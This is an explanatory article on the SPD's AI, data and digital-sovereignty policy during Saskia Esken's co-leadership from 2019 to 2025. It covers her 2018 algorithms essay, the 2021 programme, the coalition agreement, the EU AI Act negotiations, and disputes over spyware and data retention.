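# AI and digital policy in SPD programmes under Saskia Esken's co-leadership

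## Who is Saskia Esken, and how does the SPD make its digital policy?

Saskia Esken is a German politician and former software developer who co-led the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD), the country's main centre-left party, from 6 December 2019 to 27 June 2025. When she took over, the SPD was the junior partner in Angela Merkel's last government. From December 2021 it led a three-party coalition under Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and in 2025 it became the junior partner of the Christian Democrats again. In those years the party wrote a good deal about artificial intelligence, data and dependence on foreign technology, mainly in its 2021 election programme and a 2023 digital policy paper. Esken had specialised in digital policy before she became a leader, but committees wrote most of these texts, so it takes some care to identify her contribution.

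Esken was born in Stuttgart in 1961. She left university after four semesters, played music in the street, waited tables and delivered parcels, then trained in computing at a vocational college in Böblingen. She worked in software development for a short time, until her first child was born in 1994. She entered politics through parents' associations and schools policy. She has sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2013. There she joined the committee on the digital agenda and became her group's rapporteur (the member who handles a subject for the others) on privacy, IT security, digital education and e-government. In March 2019 she opposed the EU's copyright directive and its Article 13, which critics expected would push platforms to filter uploads automatically.

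The leadership became vacant in June 2019, when Andrea Nahles resigned after a disastrous European election. For the first time since 1993 the SPD asked its members to choose, and it let candidates run in pairs. Esken stood with Norbert Walter-Borjans, a former finance minister of North Rhine-Westphalia. They came second in the first round, with 21.0% to 22.7% for Scholz and Klara Geywitz, but won the second by 53.1% to 45.3%, or 114,995 votes to 98,246. The result was an upset because Scholz was vice-chancellor and had most of the party establishment behind him, while few people outside parliament knew Esken. Esken and Walter-Borjans had campaigned on inequality, redistribution and their doubts about governing with Merkel, so the vote gave Esken no particular mandate on technology.

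Lars Klingbeil replaced Walter-Borjans as co-chair in December 2021. The party's filing with the federal returning officer, SPD (2024), lists Esken and Klingbeil as chairs after another election in December 2023. Bärbel Bas succeeded Esken in June 2025, four months after the SPD fell to 16.4% in the federal election.

### Her 2018 essay on algorithms

The best measure of Esken's own views is *Algorithmen*, an essay she wrote before she became co-leader. In its subtitle she asks whether algorithms are something for politics to shape, and she answers yes. She cites the coalition agreement of 7 February 2018 and treats the start of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018 as still to come, so she must have finished the essay that spring. It appeared in June in Mohabbat Kar, Thapa and Parycek's *(Un)berechenbar?* (2018), a collection on algorithms in state and society that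 also includes pieces by Green, Christian Democratic and liberal members of parliament. Esken was then deputy digital policy spokesperson of the SPD's parliamentary group. She thanks two members of staff for their input, and the essay contains some of the party line, but she alone signed it.

Esken begins with how search engines and social networks determine what people see first, and she sees some truth in the joke that anything missing from the first page of Google's results might as well not exist. Facebook had just announced that it would rank friends' posts above those of official pages, and people were debating whether that was a good idea. Esken thinks they were missing the point, because nobody outside the company could see how the ranking worked.

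Esken's sharpest warning concerns health insurance. Some insurers in Germany were trying out discounts for customers who handed over health data. Esken grants that such data can be valuable to researchers and to a patient's own doctor, but she expects that if insurers use it, a discount for a few will become pressure on everyone. People with an existing illness would then have to either pay more or disclose facts that could raise their premium, reduce their cover or end it. That would end the solidarity principle, under which the healthy help pay for the sick. She makes a related complaint about Schufa, the credit bureau whose score helps decide whether someone gets a loan or a contract and on what terms. She writes that the public knows nothing about the algorithm and far too little about the data it uses.

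Esken sees real promise in some uses of AI, including epidemic forecasting and the Foreign Office's work on early warning of crises, which was to draw on sensors, cameras, weather stations, mobile networks and social media. Her worry is discrimination, which she says arises either because somebody programs it in or because the system learns it from data that record a discriminatory reality.

Esken is firmest on remedies where the state itself makes the decisions, and says citizens and oversight bodies may demand maximum transparency from it. She is more hesitant about companies, which treat their algorithms as trade secrets and have been backed by the courts. Schufa also argues that disclosure would invite manipulation. Esken leaves open whether consumers should have a legal right to see source code, whether seeing it would help them, and whether a public authority should inspect algorithms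 or a civil-society body could do so on its behalf. She does insist that any duty of transparency include disclosure of the data sets and an independent check of them for bias, and that the data be current, representative and properly classified.

She also wants rules to take account of whether a system decides alone, decides under human review or only advises. She fairly points out that human judgement also rests on opaque criteria and partial experience. Even perfect transparency might not prevent social harm, so she would consider limiting, sector by sector, where algorithms are used and what effects they may have.

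Esken considered existing law inadequate. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing. She pointed out that this leaves a gap when a score only prepares a decision and a human signs it off. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that gap in December 2023 by ruling in a Schufa case that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

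The essay proposes one new inspection regime, the "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the associations that test German cars for roadworthiness. Supervisory authorities would be able to check, on reasonable suspicion, whether an insurer's algorithm discriminates or an AI system draws false conclusions. Esken quotes the idea from the SPD's 2017 election programme. She also welcomes the data ethics commission that the coalition had just agreed to set up, and would like a parliamentary inquiry into the ethics of algorithms and data. She does not discuss who should be liable when an automated decision does damage.

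### Terms in the later texts

The party texts of the following years use several terms that are missing from the essay, though some of the ideas are there.

*Digital sovereignty* is the ability of people, firms and states to use and shape digital technology without depending on a few suppliers or foreign powers. *Open source* software has code that anyone may read, change and share. Its supporters value it partly for digital sovereignty, because a public office that can take its software to another supplier depends less on its current one.

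*Common-good orientation* (Gemeinwohlorientierung) is the demand that data and technology serve the public interest and not only their owners' profit. Esken comes close to this demand in her closing lines, where she entrusts the promise of shared knowledge and abundant data to society as a whole. A *data trustee* is a neutral body that manages access to data on behalf of the people or organisations it comes from. In her insurance example, a trustee could give medical researchers access to patients' records and deny it to insurers.

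The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, and its list of high-risk uses includes two of Esken's cases from 2018, credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance.

### How the party writes its texts

The SPD had a digital policy long before Esken led it. At its Berlin conference in December 2011, the SPD (2011) adopted a motion from its executive that the party's basic values must take root in the "digital society" as they had after the industrial revolution. The texts of Esken's years start from #DigitalLeben ("digital life"), the programme of 2015. To develop it, the SPD (2014) planned to put ten questions to a hundred public figures between September 2014 and February 2015, and to gather proposals from party branches and online, from members and non-members.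 Conference delegates would decide on the programme at the end of 2015. Meanwhile, the party's commission on basic values contributed a discussion paper, *Sozialdemokratische Grundwerte in der Digitalen Gesellschaft* (SPD-Grundwertekommission, 2015), on what it called the fourth industrial revolution.

Party documents on AI come in several kinds, and they differ a good deal in who stands behind them.

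| Text | Who drafts it | Who decides on it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election programme | The party executive, usually after a wider consultation | Conference delegates | A promise to voters, which coalition partners may block |
| Coalition agreement | Negotiators from all the governing parties, in subject groups | Each party by its own procedure | Binds the partners politically, but is not law |
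| Conference resolution | The executive, a party branch or another body with the right to move motions | Conference delegates | The party's official position, with no legal hold on ministers |
| Executive paper | The executive or a group working for it | The executive | The leadership's position, which a conference can overrule |
| Parliamentary group paper | Members of the Bundestag and their staff | The parliamentary group | Guides the group's work in parliament, not the party's programme |

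The SPD used the first of these procedures for the 2017 election. In November 2016, a programme commission published ideas for what the SPD (2016) called a broad public debate. The executive then submitted its draft, the SPD's *Es ist Zeit für mehr Gerechtigkeit* (2017), to a special conference on 25 June 2017 as a lead motion, the main text on which delegates vote.

More groups have a say in coalition agreements. In the 2013 talks, a sub-group on digital affairs, the UAG Digitale Agenda, drafted its own chapter, *Digitale Agenda für Deutschland 2013-2017*, with fast and neutral internet access for all as an early item. A sub-group can only propose text, and the parties' leaders may trim it before they sign. The SPD then needs approval from within the party. In 2018 it put the finished agreement to a members' vote, and 66% approved.

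Hardly any of these documents name an individual. The SPD's *Beschlüsse des Parteikonvents* (2016), the record of a smaller delegates' assembly, lists each motion with its mover and the outcome, but the movers are bodies such as the executive or the Gelsenkirchen branch. The SPD's *Wir schreiben Deutschlands Zukunft* (2015), passed by the conference of 10 to 12 December 2015, has a date, a resolution number and a motion code at its head. Papers from parliament are similar. A project group called #NeueErfolge, one of six, drew up the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Digitalisierung für den Fortschritt*.

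### What would tie a text to Esken

As co-chair, Esken shared responsibility for every programme and lead motion that the executive put forward from December 2019 on, but that does not show that she chose any of the wording. A record that she sat on the drafting group, or a motion with her signature, would be better evidence. A speech or interview in which she argues for a demand shows that she backed it, and if it predates the text, it may also show where the demand came from. Colleagues can describe closed meetings, but their accounts need corroboration because they have an interest in claiming credit and continuing quarrels.

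A later programme's likeness to the 2018 essay is weaker evidence of Esken's influence than it looks. A programme that calls for the inspection of algorithms agrees with her, for example, but she took that idea from the party. From December 2021 her influence is also harder to separate from that of her co-leader, Klingbeil, who had worked on digital policy too. In the coalition talks after the 2017 election, he was one of three leaders of the working group on digital policy, and Esken was a member. It is therefore documented that she took part in negotiating the digital part of the 2018 agreement, but not which sentences she wrote.

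Privacy had been Esken's subject for years before the dispute over Germany's Corona contact-tracing app in spring 2020. The app was meant to warn people who had been near someone infected. The research service of the Bundestag (2020) describes two camps among the developers. One wanted to send an infected person's anonymous contact list to a central database, while the other wanted a decentralised system in which each phone does the matching itself and no authority holds the contacts. According to a Bundestag paper with questions to the government, the government first favoured the central design but dropped it on 26 April.

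Three days later Jens Zimmermann, the SPD group's digital policy spokesperson, welcomed the change. In *Zügige und transparente Entwicklung der Corona-App notwendig*, Zimmermann (2020) calls decentralised storage "our demand", meaning the group's, and complains that the late change of course had delayed the app further. He also spoke for the group at the launch in June, praising the decentralised design in *Verspätet aber technisch ausgereift*. The April statement shows that the SPD's members of parliament wanted decentralised storage, but it does not mention Esken, who had by then led the party for almost five months. A preference for decentralised storage would fit everything she had written about data in 2018, but that is an inference from her essay.

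## What did the SPD's 2021 election programme promise on AI, data and digital sovereignty?

In its programme for the September 2021 federal election, the SPD promised a law that would make large companies share data for the common good. Delegates adopted the programme at a special conference on 9 May 2021. It set out four "missions for the future": a climate-neutral Germany, Europe's most modern transport system, digital sovereignty and a better health service (SPD, 2021). Much of the digital section (section 2.3, pages 13 to 16) is about public services, such as gigabit internet for every household and business, a device for every pupil and a cheap internet tariff for people on low incomes. The more radical promises concern data and the power of the big platforms, and there is very little about AI.

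### The data law

The SPD complained that a few "data monopolists" had the use of data that could serve everyone. Its proposed data law would require large companies to share data for the common good. The state would set up public data trustees and support a trustworthy infrastructure for sharing. To prevent anyone from drawing conclusions about individuals from the shared data, the party also promised to fund anonymisation techniques and push for criminal penalties for anyone who reverses the anonymisation.

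Under a separate rule, a public body could require firms to return data they collect while working for it. The state would also set an example by opening its own data to the public.

The party did not define "large company", list the purposes that count as the common good, or settle whether firms would be paid and who would rule on disputes. An election programme can leave these details to the later bill, but they determine whether the law would change much.

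Suppose a company runs the navigation app that most drivers in a city use, and records where and when each trip starts and ends. The city wants to plan bus routes for commuters, which is a plausible common-good purpose, so the company would have to share its trip data. The SPD did not specify how, but the obvious way is through a public trustee. The trustee would delete names and device numbers and combine the trips into totals, such as 400 cars driving from one suburb to the industrial estate between seven and eight in the morning. The city would receive these totals, and a university or a local firm planning a shuttle service might get them too.

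Combining trips into totals protects people better than deleting their names. If a car leaves the same farmhouse at five every Monday and stops at a dialysis clinic, a neighbour can work out who is driving. Under the promised ban, a recipient of the data who traced such a trip to a person would commit a crime. A small firm that rents out bicycles under a contract with the city might be too small for the general duty to share data, but the city could still demand the data collected under the contract.

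### From "data for all" to the common good

The idea came from Andrea Nahles, Esken's predecessor as party leader. In an article for the business daily Handelsblatt, Nahles proposed that any company that exceeded a set market share for a set period should have to publish an anonymous, representative part of its data for competitors and start-ups to use. In her discussion paper of 12 February 2019, *Digitaler Fortschritt durch ein Daten-für-Alle-Gesetz*, she presented the proposal as part of a broader aim that everyone should profit from digital change. At the time, two government-appointed expert commissions were working on data ethics and competition law, and a commentary from the think tank interface noted that concrete solutions were still lacking.

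After Nahles resigned, the SPD built on her paper in a resolution later in 2019. The party called for strong state regulation because it did not want to rely on market forces and companies' self-regulation alone.

By early 2021 the proposal had shrunk to a bracketed mention in the SPD executive's resolution of 7 February, *Zukunftsmissionen für unser Land* (2021), which listed a data-sharing rule as one way to help new firms enter data-driven markets. Three months later the election programme proposed a separate law, with trustees and a new purpose. Nahles's article had been about competition, and a start-up that wanted a search company's data to build a rival search engine would have been an obvious beneficiary. Under the programme's wording, that start-up would presumably have to show that its product served the common good. The programme also dropped the market-share threshold, which had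 been the clearest test of which companies the law would cover.

### Objections to compulsory sharing

Companies could object that sharing their data would give away trade secrets. Competitors can see from trip records where the demand is, and firms have less reason to pay for collecting data they must hand over. The programme's safeguards protect individuals but not business secrets. The SPD made a political case for overriding companies' interests. In a paper on access to data, the digital working group of the SPD-Fraktion, the party's parliamentary group, argues that companies' exclusive access to the raw material of innovation locks society into a path and undermines political sovereignty. That argument supports some compulsory sharing, but it offers no way to distinguish data the public needs from data that would expose a business.

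The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the detail that makes data useful also makes people recognisable. In *Daten für alle (?)* (2020), the Stiftung Datenschutz, a German data protection foundation, saw common ground between data protection and a duty to share data, since both aim to correct imbalances of power. The party's Cologne-Ehrenfeld branch was more worried about the risk and asked the conference to rule out conclusions about individuals, whether from small data sets or from merging large databases. Delegates accepted this in altered form, according to the SPD's book of amendments (2021). The final text has the general ban but doesn't mention small data sets or merged databases, the two ways anonymous data usually stop being anonymous. Criminal penalties may deter people, but they work only if someone notices the offence and the offender is within reach of a German court.

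In *Digitalpolitik ernst nehmen*, a motion for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), Cotar, Schulz and colleagues (2021) attacked the data strategy of the government in which the SPD was junior partner. They did not address the SPD's programme, but several of their points apply to it. They rejected any general duty to share data, even non-personal data. They accepted a duty to share certain data in especially data-driven markets, but only if it did not strengthen large platforms against smaller firms. They also opposed new bureaucracy around data trustees, but wanted the state to accredit or certify trustees, bind them to duties of loyalty and punish breaches, which would itself take some administration.

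The SPD had an answer to concerns about large platforms, since the duty it proposed would apply to large companies. Its only answer to concerns about bureaucracy was its general argument from 2019 that the market would not do the job by itself. It did not estimate how many trustees Germany would need or what they would cost.

### Platforms and digital sovereignty

To weaken the large platforms further, the party promised to make interoperability compulsory by law, so that people could send messages between different messenger services or social networks, or switch between them. People stay with a messenger largely because their friends use it, and interoperability would remove that reason. In February the executive had aimed this demand at very large "gatekeeper" companies and relied on two planned EU laws. The final programme has no such limit, so small messenger services might also have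 had to become interoperable.

The SPD wanted more preventive checks in competition law, under which authorities usually act after a company has abused its power. It also wanted new European instruments to restrain overly powerful platforms or, if necessary, break them up. At the request of the Jena branch, delegates added a commitment to net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all traffic alike.

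Other promises concerned dependence on foreign suppliers. The party wanted Europe to develop and make its own network components so that the security of its networks would not depend solely on American and Chinese manufacturers. It also wanted publicly funded software to be open source "where possible", which could allow many exceptions. The SPD supported a European cloud infrastructure, but its one sentence on the subject does not specify who would build it or whether public offices would have to use it.

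### How little there is about AI

Section 2.3 mentions artificial intelligence by name only once, in a list of technologies that deserve support, along with chip manufacturing, quantum technology and cloud computing. Elsewhere, the SPD lists AI among the research fields it wants to fund and promises to establish arms control for AI, with the goal of banning lethal autonomous weapons.

The programme's rules for AI are in one paragraph about "self-learning systems and algorithms". The SPD starts with everyday recommendations of songs, trainers and routes, and acknowledges that such systems can make life easier. It wanted "stringent" regulation and oversight to ensure that they are transparent and free of discrimination, and that the aim of an algorithmic decision is clearly defined and open to checking. These demands are close to Esken's 2018 essay but much less detailed, because the SPD did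 not name a supervisory body or ask for checks on training data. It also did not mention the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed less than three weeks before the conference.

The Greifswald branch wanted to go further and reject algorithmic decisions in public administration altogether, but delegates voted this down. The proposal would have been hard to reconcile with another promise in the same section, that people should where possible receive the benefits they are entitled to automatically, without having to apply.

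The executive had been more enthusiastic about AI in February. It had wanted public offices to use AI in their internal work and saw an opportunity in AI and robotics for diagnosis and treatment. The programme's digital and health sections included neither idea.

The programme's most concrete promise on AI is in its chapter on work. The SPD wanted to give works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a company, real co-determination rights over the use of new technologies such as AI. Where co-determination applies under German law, an employer generally needs the council's agreement or a ruling from an arbitration board. The party also promised a law on employee data protection. If higher productivity reduced the amount of work, the SPD wanted everyone to benefit and would support unions that fought for shorter hours. The programme treated AI mainly as a matter of industry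 and labour and, apart from weapons, did not address the risks of the most capable systems.

### How the programme compared with others

König and Siewert (2021), in *Digitalpolitik der Parteien zur Bundestagswahl 2021*, compared the programmes of the parties then in the Bundestag. The two political scientists used software to find sentences containing any of 87 keywords, such as "digital" or "data". They discarded those unrelated to digital matters and sorted the rest into 18 themes. That gave them 1,389 sentences for 2021, against 831 in 2017 and 571 in 2013. On average, just under a tenth of each programme dealt with digital matters, about three times the share in 2013. The SPD was in the leading group with the liberal FDP and the Christian Democrats, who had the highest share at about 12%.

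The parties differed more in what they wrote about. The percentages below are shares of each party's digital sentences.

| Party | Largest theme | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | Culture and media, 13.8% | Economy, 13.8% | Education and science, 10.3% |
| CDU/CSU | Security, 17.4% | E-government, 14.7% | Economy, 10.8% |
| FDP | E-government, 13.7% | Security, 12.9% | Economy, 11% |
| Greens | E-government, 14.8% | Economy, 10.3% | Security, 9.7% |
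| Left | Education and science, 13.7% | Open and equal access, 9.2% | Working conditions, 8.9% |
| AfD | Security, 12.3% | E-government, 12.3% | Privacy, 12.3% |

König and Siewert were surprised by how much the SPD wrote about culture and media. The party also shared the Left's interest in working conditions, which fits its promise to works councils. Across all parties, privacy fell from 11% of sentences about digital policy in 2013 to 5% in 2021, and the parties wrote little about possible discrimination by algorithms. The SPD's thin treatment of AI was therefore fairly typical of that election.

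König and Siewert point out that their method measures only how much parties stress a theme, not what they would do about it. The SPD's data law would have been a large intervention in the economy, but it fills one paragraph, so a count of sentences gives it little weight.

### Esken's part, and the votes on state spyware

The documents do not link Esken to any particular passage of the programme. The programme's pages bear the name of the party executive, which she co-chaired, and the 19 amendments to the digital section came from party branches and one working group. Delegates accepted nine of these, six of them with changes, rejected seven and treated three as settled. As the party's candidate for chancellor, Olaf Scholz was the main face of the campaign.

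There is better evidence of Esken's views on state spyware, on which she publicly disagreed with her own side. The programme includes a short sentence against keeping digital back doors open, meaning weaknesses that let someone get around a system's protection. The Jena branch had wanted the SPD to "resolutely" oppose demands for back doors, but delegates softened the wording. They accepted a sentence from Dresden that treats secure end-to-end encryption, which only sender and recipient can undo, as a matter of course.

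On 10 June 2021, a month after the conference, the Bundestag passed a law that allows all of Germany's intelligence services to plant spyware on people's devices. The software reads messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Verfassungsblog's *Staatstrojaner für Nachrichtendienste* (2021) explains that the law also permits an extended form of this surveillance that is more intrusive than the police powers already in force, and predicts a challenge at the Constitutional Court. The Christian Democrats and the SPD also voted to give the Federal Police such powers. *The German Bundestag passed new wiretapping laws for secret services and the Federal Police* (2021) reports that the police could use them even against people who had not yet committed a crime. The Federal Police law never took effect because the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, refused its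 consent later that month.

The votes for these laws were at least hard to reconcile with the programme's promise. Spyware often gets onto a phone through a flaw in its software, and an authority that wants to keep using the flaw has a reason not to report it. A flaw kept open in this way is a back door, and criminals can use it too. The digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2021) therefore objected that the intelligence law would weaken the security of digital communication. Supporters could say that the laws were consistent with the programme, since spyware leaves encryption intact and does not require manufacturers to build in a secret entrance. The programme was also for the next parliament, and the SPD was still governing with the Christian Democrats, which may explain the votes but does not remove the contradiction.

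Esken publicly opposed a state spyware law that her party had helped to pass. Basic Thinking (2021), a German technology site, quotes her tweet that she still considered state spyware wrong, "especially in the hands of intelligence services". She called it a fundamental intrusion into civil liberties and a security risk for the economy. The tweet does not show how she voted in the roll call.

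## What survived in the 2021 coalition agreement, and what did the government deliver?

The SPD left the coalition talks of autumn 2021 with stronger promises on encryption and open source than it had made to voters, but with a much weaker data law. Most of the digital plans in its agreement with the Greens and the liberal FDP, *Mehr Fortschritt wagen* (2021), are in the chapter on the modern state and innovation. The passages on surveillance come later, under home affairs. The coalition broke up in November 2024, before passing several of the laws it had promised.

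| Subject | SPD's 2021 programme | Coalition agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules | "Stringent" regulation and oversight | Support for the AI Act, but no advance regulation that hinders innovation | Partly weakened |
| Biometric recognition in public | None in the digital section | EU law should rule it out | Added |
| Scoring of citizens by the state | None in the digital section | EU law should rule out automated scoring with AI | Added |
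| Companies' data | Large companies must share data for the common good | Public authorities get access where they need it for basic services | Weakened |
| Data trustees | The state sets up public trustees | A data institute develops models for trustees | Weakened |
| Undoing anonymisation | Criminal penalties | Criminal penalties | Kept |
| Open source | Publicly funded software "where possible" | The normal rule for development contracts | Strengthened |
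| Encryption | No back doors | A right to encryption, and a duty on the state to close security holes | Strengthened |
| Data retention | None in the digital section | Storage for a specific reason, on a judge's order | Added |

The AI passage is a compromise that is hard to put into practice. The parties backed the AI Act but also promised to avoid "ex-ante" rules that hinder innovation. The Act works largely through ex-ante rules, which a product must meet before it reaches the market. The ban on scoring is also narrower than the concern Esken raised in 2018, because it covers only the state and she had written about Schufa, a private company.

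Under the weaker data law, the city that wanted a navigation company's trip data to plan its buses would still have had a good claim, because public transport is a basic public service, but a university or a start-up would not. The parties wanted to improve access to data for start-ups and smaller firms but did not oblige anyone to supply it. They went further than the SPD's programme on the state's own data by promising a legal right to it.

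The three parties reversed part of the policy on security holes that the SPD had voted for in June. They promised that the state would neither buy security holes nor keep them open, and that every public body would report the ones it knew of to the federal IT security office. They also wanted a new Federal Police law without spyware powers. But they promised only to review the domestic intelligence service's use of spyware, so the powers Esken had criticised in her tweet stayed in place for the time being.

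The SPD's coalition partners had also wanted much of this. The Greens had campaigned in 2021 against facial recognition in public, state hacking and data retention without cause, and had long favoured open source. The FDP had also long opposed data retention, and its parliamentary group had asked the Bundestag for a right to encryption in 2018. The added and strengthened promises are therefore poor evidence of SPD influence, let alone Esken's. The agreement does not indicate who cut down the duty to share data.

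### Who negotiated it

The parties divided the talks among 22 working groups. In the digital affairs group, Jens Zimmermann, the SPD parliamentary group's digital spokesperson, led for his party, Malte Spitz for the Greens and Andreas Pinkwart for the FDP. The other SPD members were Falko Mohrs, Jan Pörksen and Elvan Korkmaz-Emre. The Greens also sent Jan Philipp Albrecht, who had steered the GDPR through the European Parliament. Christine Lambrecht (SPD), Konstantin von Notz (Greens) and Wolfgang Kubicki (FDP) led another group on home affairs and civil liberties.

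Esken was in neither group but belonged to the SPD's seven-member main negotiating team, with Scholz, Walter-Borjans, Klingbeil and three others. This gave her a say in the whole agreement and a chance to object to passages she disliked. Her membership does not show that she drafted the digital chapter or fought for any part of it, and her connection to the text is less direct than in 2018, when she sat in the digital working group.

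On 4 December 2021 delegates to a special SPD conference approved the agreement with 98.8% of the vote. The vote covered a whole programme for government, including a higher minimum wage and a new chancellor from their own party, so it is weak evidence of what delegates thought of the digital chapter. It also suggests that Esken and the other leaders had little persuading to do.

### The AI Act

Zimmermann and his colleagues Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn spoke for the SPD's members of parliament on the AI Act and set out their position in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's statement *KI-Verordnung* (1 April 2022). Zimmermann and Marvi accepted that the rules should get stricter as the risk rises. They rejected social scoring and biometric identification in public spaces, meaning software that recognises passers-by from their faces. They also wanted a public register of AI systems, a right to have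 decisions explained and corrected, and an early start on a national supervisory authority.

That September the Czech government, which was chairing the member states' talks, proposed a looser way of classifying systems as high-risk. The German government objected. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), Marvi supported the objection and warned of a back door for providers of risky systems. He also called for independent checks on high-risk systems. This was the closest the group came to the "Algorithmen-TÜV" of Esken's essay, although she had wanted authorities to inspect systems on suspicion and Marvi wanted routine checks.

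The group expanded its demands in January 2023 with a list of twelve points on the negotiations. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), Marvi added emotion recognition to the red lines and defended a broad definition of AI, while Zorn said the member states' position urgently needed improvement. In June the European Parliament adopted a stricter text, which the group welcomed in another statement, also titled *KI-Verordnung* (2023). Zorn insisted that nobody should now change the agreed bans. He also pointed to a gap in the original proposals, which let companies certify their own high-risk systems.

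By autumn the government faced criticism from both right and left. In the debate of 13 October, which the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) summarises, Ronja Kemmer of the Christian Democrats warned that AI companies would leave if the rules went too far. Petra Sitte of the Left saw loopholes for large technology companies.

Sitte criticised the government more sharply in the digital committee on 8 November, arguing that it was about to accept retrospective facial recognition, in which the police search recorded footage instead of watching live, and that this contradicted the coalition agreement. She cited objections from almost thirty civil society organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the European digital rights network EDRi. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), Marvi praised the Left's demands on transparency and labelling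 but did not answer the point about facial recognition. He also thought it too early to name a supervisory authority, though his own group had asked in April 2022 for an early start. Esken appears in the minutes only on the list of members, as one of the SPD's ten substitutes.

The coalition parties disagreed with each other mainly about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. At the same meeting, the FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser thanked the government for opposing what he saw as overregulation of them. That month Germany, France and Italy proposed regulating these models only through codes of conduct. In December the EU's negotiators chose binding rules, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023), Marvi and Zorn welcomed the end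 of self-regulation, and so in effect the defeat of a proposal from their own government. They were equally pleased that the negotiators had not classed all generative AI as high-risk.

They called the failure to ban real-time biometric identification regrettable, but took comfort that its use was limited in time and place and restricted to purposes such as finding kidnap victims or averting a terrorist threat. The final Act also lets the police use it to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

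Germany's approval of the EU's AI Act remained in doubt until the end of January 2024, mainly because of reservations in the FDP. On 2 February, the day the member states voted, Marvi and Zorn were "relieved" that the government was now united behind the Act. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), they argued that it would be fatal to throw away years of negotiation because of the remaining compromises. They wanted Germany to use the leeway the Act gives member states, for example to set stricter national limits on biometric identification.

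On its red lines, the group got a ban on social scoring, a ban on emotion recognition only at work and in education, and a ban on live facial recognition with exceptions for the police. It did not get general independent checks, because most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves. The group was probably right to accept this compromise, since rejecting it would have left Europe with none of the bans. But the government did not achieve the full exclusion of biometric recognition in public that it had promised to seek.

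The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities. A draft law of September 2025 would give the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications. That would largely meet the SPD group's wish for a single strong authority, though much later than the group had wanted.

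### The data institute and the missing budget

The data institute was meant to make data easier to obtain, promote common standards and establish models for data trustees and licences. The planned data law would have supplied the legal basis, including for authorities' access to company data. In August 2022 the government made the institute one of 18 flagship projects in its digital strategy (Bundesregierung, *Digitalstrategie*, 2022). The strategy also included a right to encryption and a ban on social scoring. Its headline aim was to move Germany from 13th place into the top ten of the EU's digital ranking, in which it was fourth for connectivity but 18th for digital public services.

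The government did not deliver the general data law. EU legislation filled part of the gap, above all the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It gives users access to data from their connected devices and lets public bodies demand company data in cases of exceptional need, such as a disaster. Ordinary bus planning is very unlikely to qualify, so the city in the example got less than the coalition had promised, and much less than the SPD had promised.

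The Christian Democrats blamed the government's organisation. The coalition had promised to bring digital responsibilities together and create a central digital budget on top of existing funds. Scholz renamed the transport ministry the Ministry for Digital and Transport on 8 December 2021, but his order also moved responsibilities between other ministries. The opposition's questions about these changes, answered in Bundesregierung (2022), note that computer games went to the economy ministry. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Umsetzungs- und Finanzierungsstand der Digitalstrategie der Bundesregierung*, a list of questions from November 2023, again criticises the scattered responsibilities and adds that none of the draft budgets for 2022, 2023 and 2024 contained the digital budget.

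The opposition had an interest in this account, which credited its own years in power with the progress now at risk. But the government did not contradict it on the budget. The government had announced in its strategy that three ministries and the Chancellery would draw up a plan for the money. In December 2023 the Bundesregierung (2023) replied that each ministry paid for its measures from its own budget, and that any future digital budget was a matter for the budget process and parliament. It also conceded that its monitoring database recorded the progress of individual projects rather than progress towards the strategy's 135 targets. A project could therefore be on schedule even if its target was still far off.

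The government that took office in May 2025 did not update these figures. When asked what had become of the strategy, it cited its predecessor's answer of January 2025 as the last reliable data.

### Data retention

Data retention means requiring phone and internet companies to store records of everybody's connections in case the police need them later. The coalition had instead chosen "quick freeze", in which companies preserve data only when there is a specific suspicion and a judge orders it. Nancy Faeser, the SPD interior minister, soon departed from this approach. The left-wing weekly Jungle World reported in 2022 that she considered it essential to store data that could identify offenders. The paper judged that bringing back retention without cause would break the agreement.

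On 20 September 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union found Germany's existing data retention rules incompatible with EU law, but it allowed some forms of storage. According to eucrim's *CJEU*, Faeser then wanted to retain IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, while the FDP justice minister, Marco Buschmann, wanted quick freeze. Faeser argued that if a company has already deleted an address, there is nothing left to freeze, and that in cases of child abuse online the address may be the only lead. Buschmann objected that storing everybody's data treats the whole population as possible suspects.

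The SPD's members of parliament moved towards Faeser's position. In a 2024 position paper, they said they wanted to examine new retention rules "with an open mind", heise online's *Surveillance* reports, although courts had stopped two earlier attempts in which the SPD had taken part. Buschmann sent a quick-freeze bill to the other ministries in October 2024. In *Durchbruch im Streit um Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (2024), the FDP celebrated this as a victory over objections from Faeser and the SPD. The coalition collapsed three weeks later, and the bill never became law. In 2025 the SPD agreed with the Christian Democrats to make companies store IP addresses for three months. Some in the party still object. SPD Berlin's motion *Keine anlasslosen Datenspeicherung* (2026) calls for quick freeze to replace storage without cause.

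### Scanning private messages

The coalition had agreed to reject any scanning of private communication, but Germany did not clearly oppose the European Commission's May 2022 proposal to let authorities order services to search messages for child abuse material. The Greens and the FDP wanted to vote against the plan, while Faeser's ministry wavered until 2024, when she distanced herself at least from the version then before the member states, according to a later article in Jungle World.

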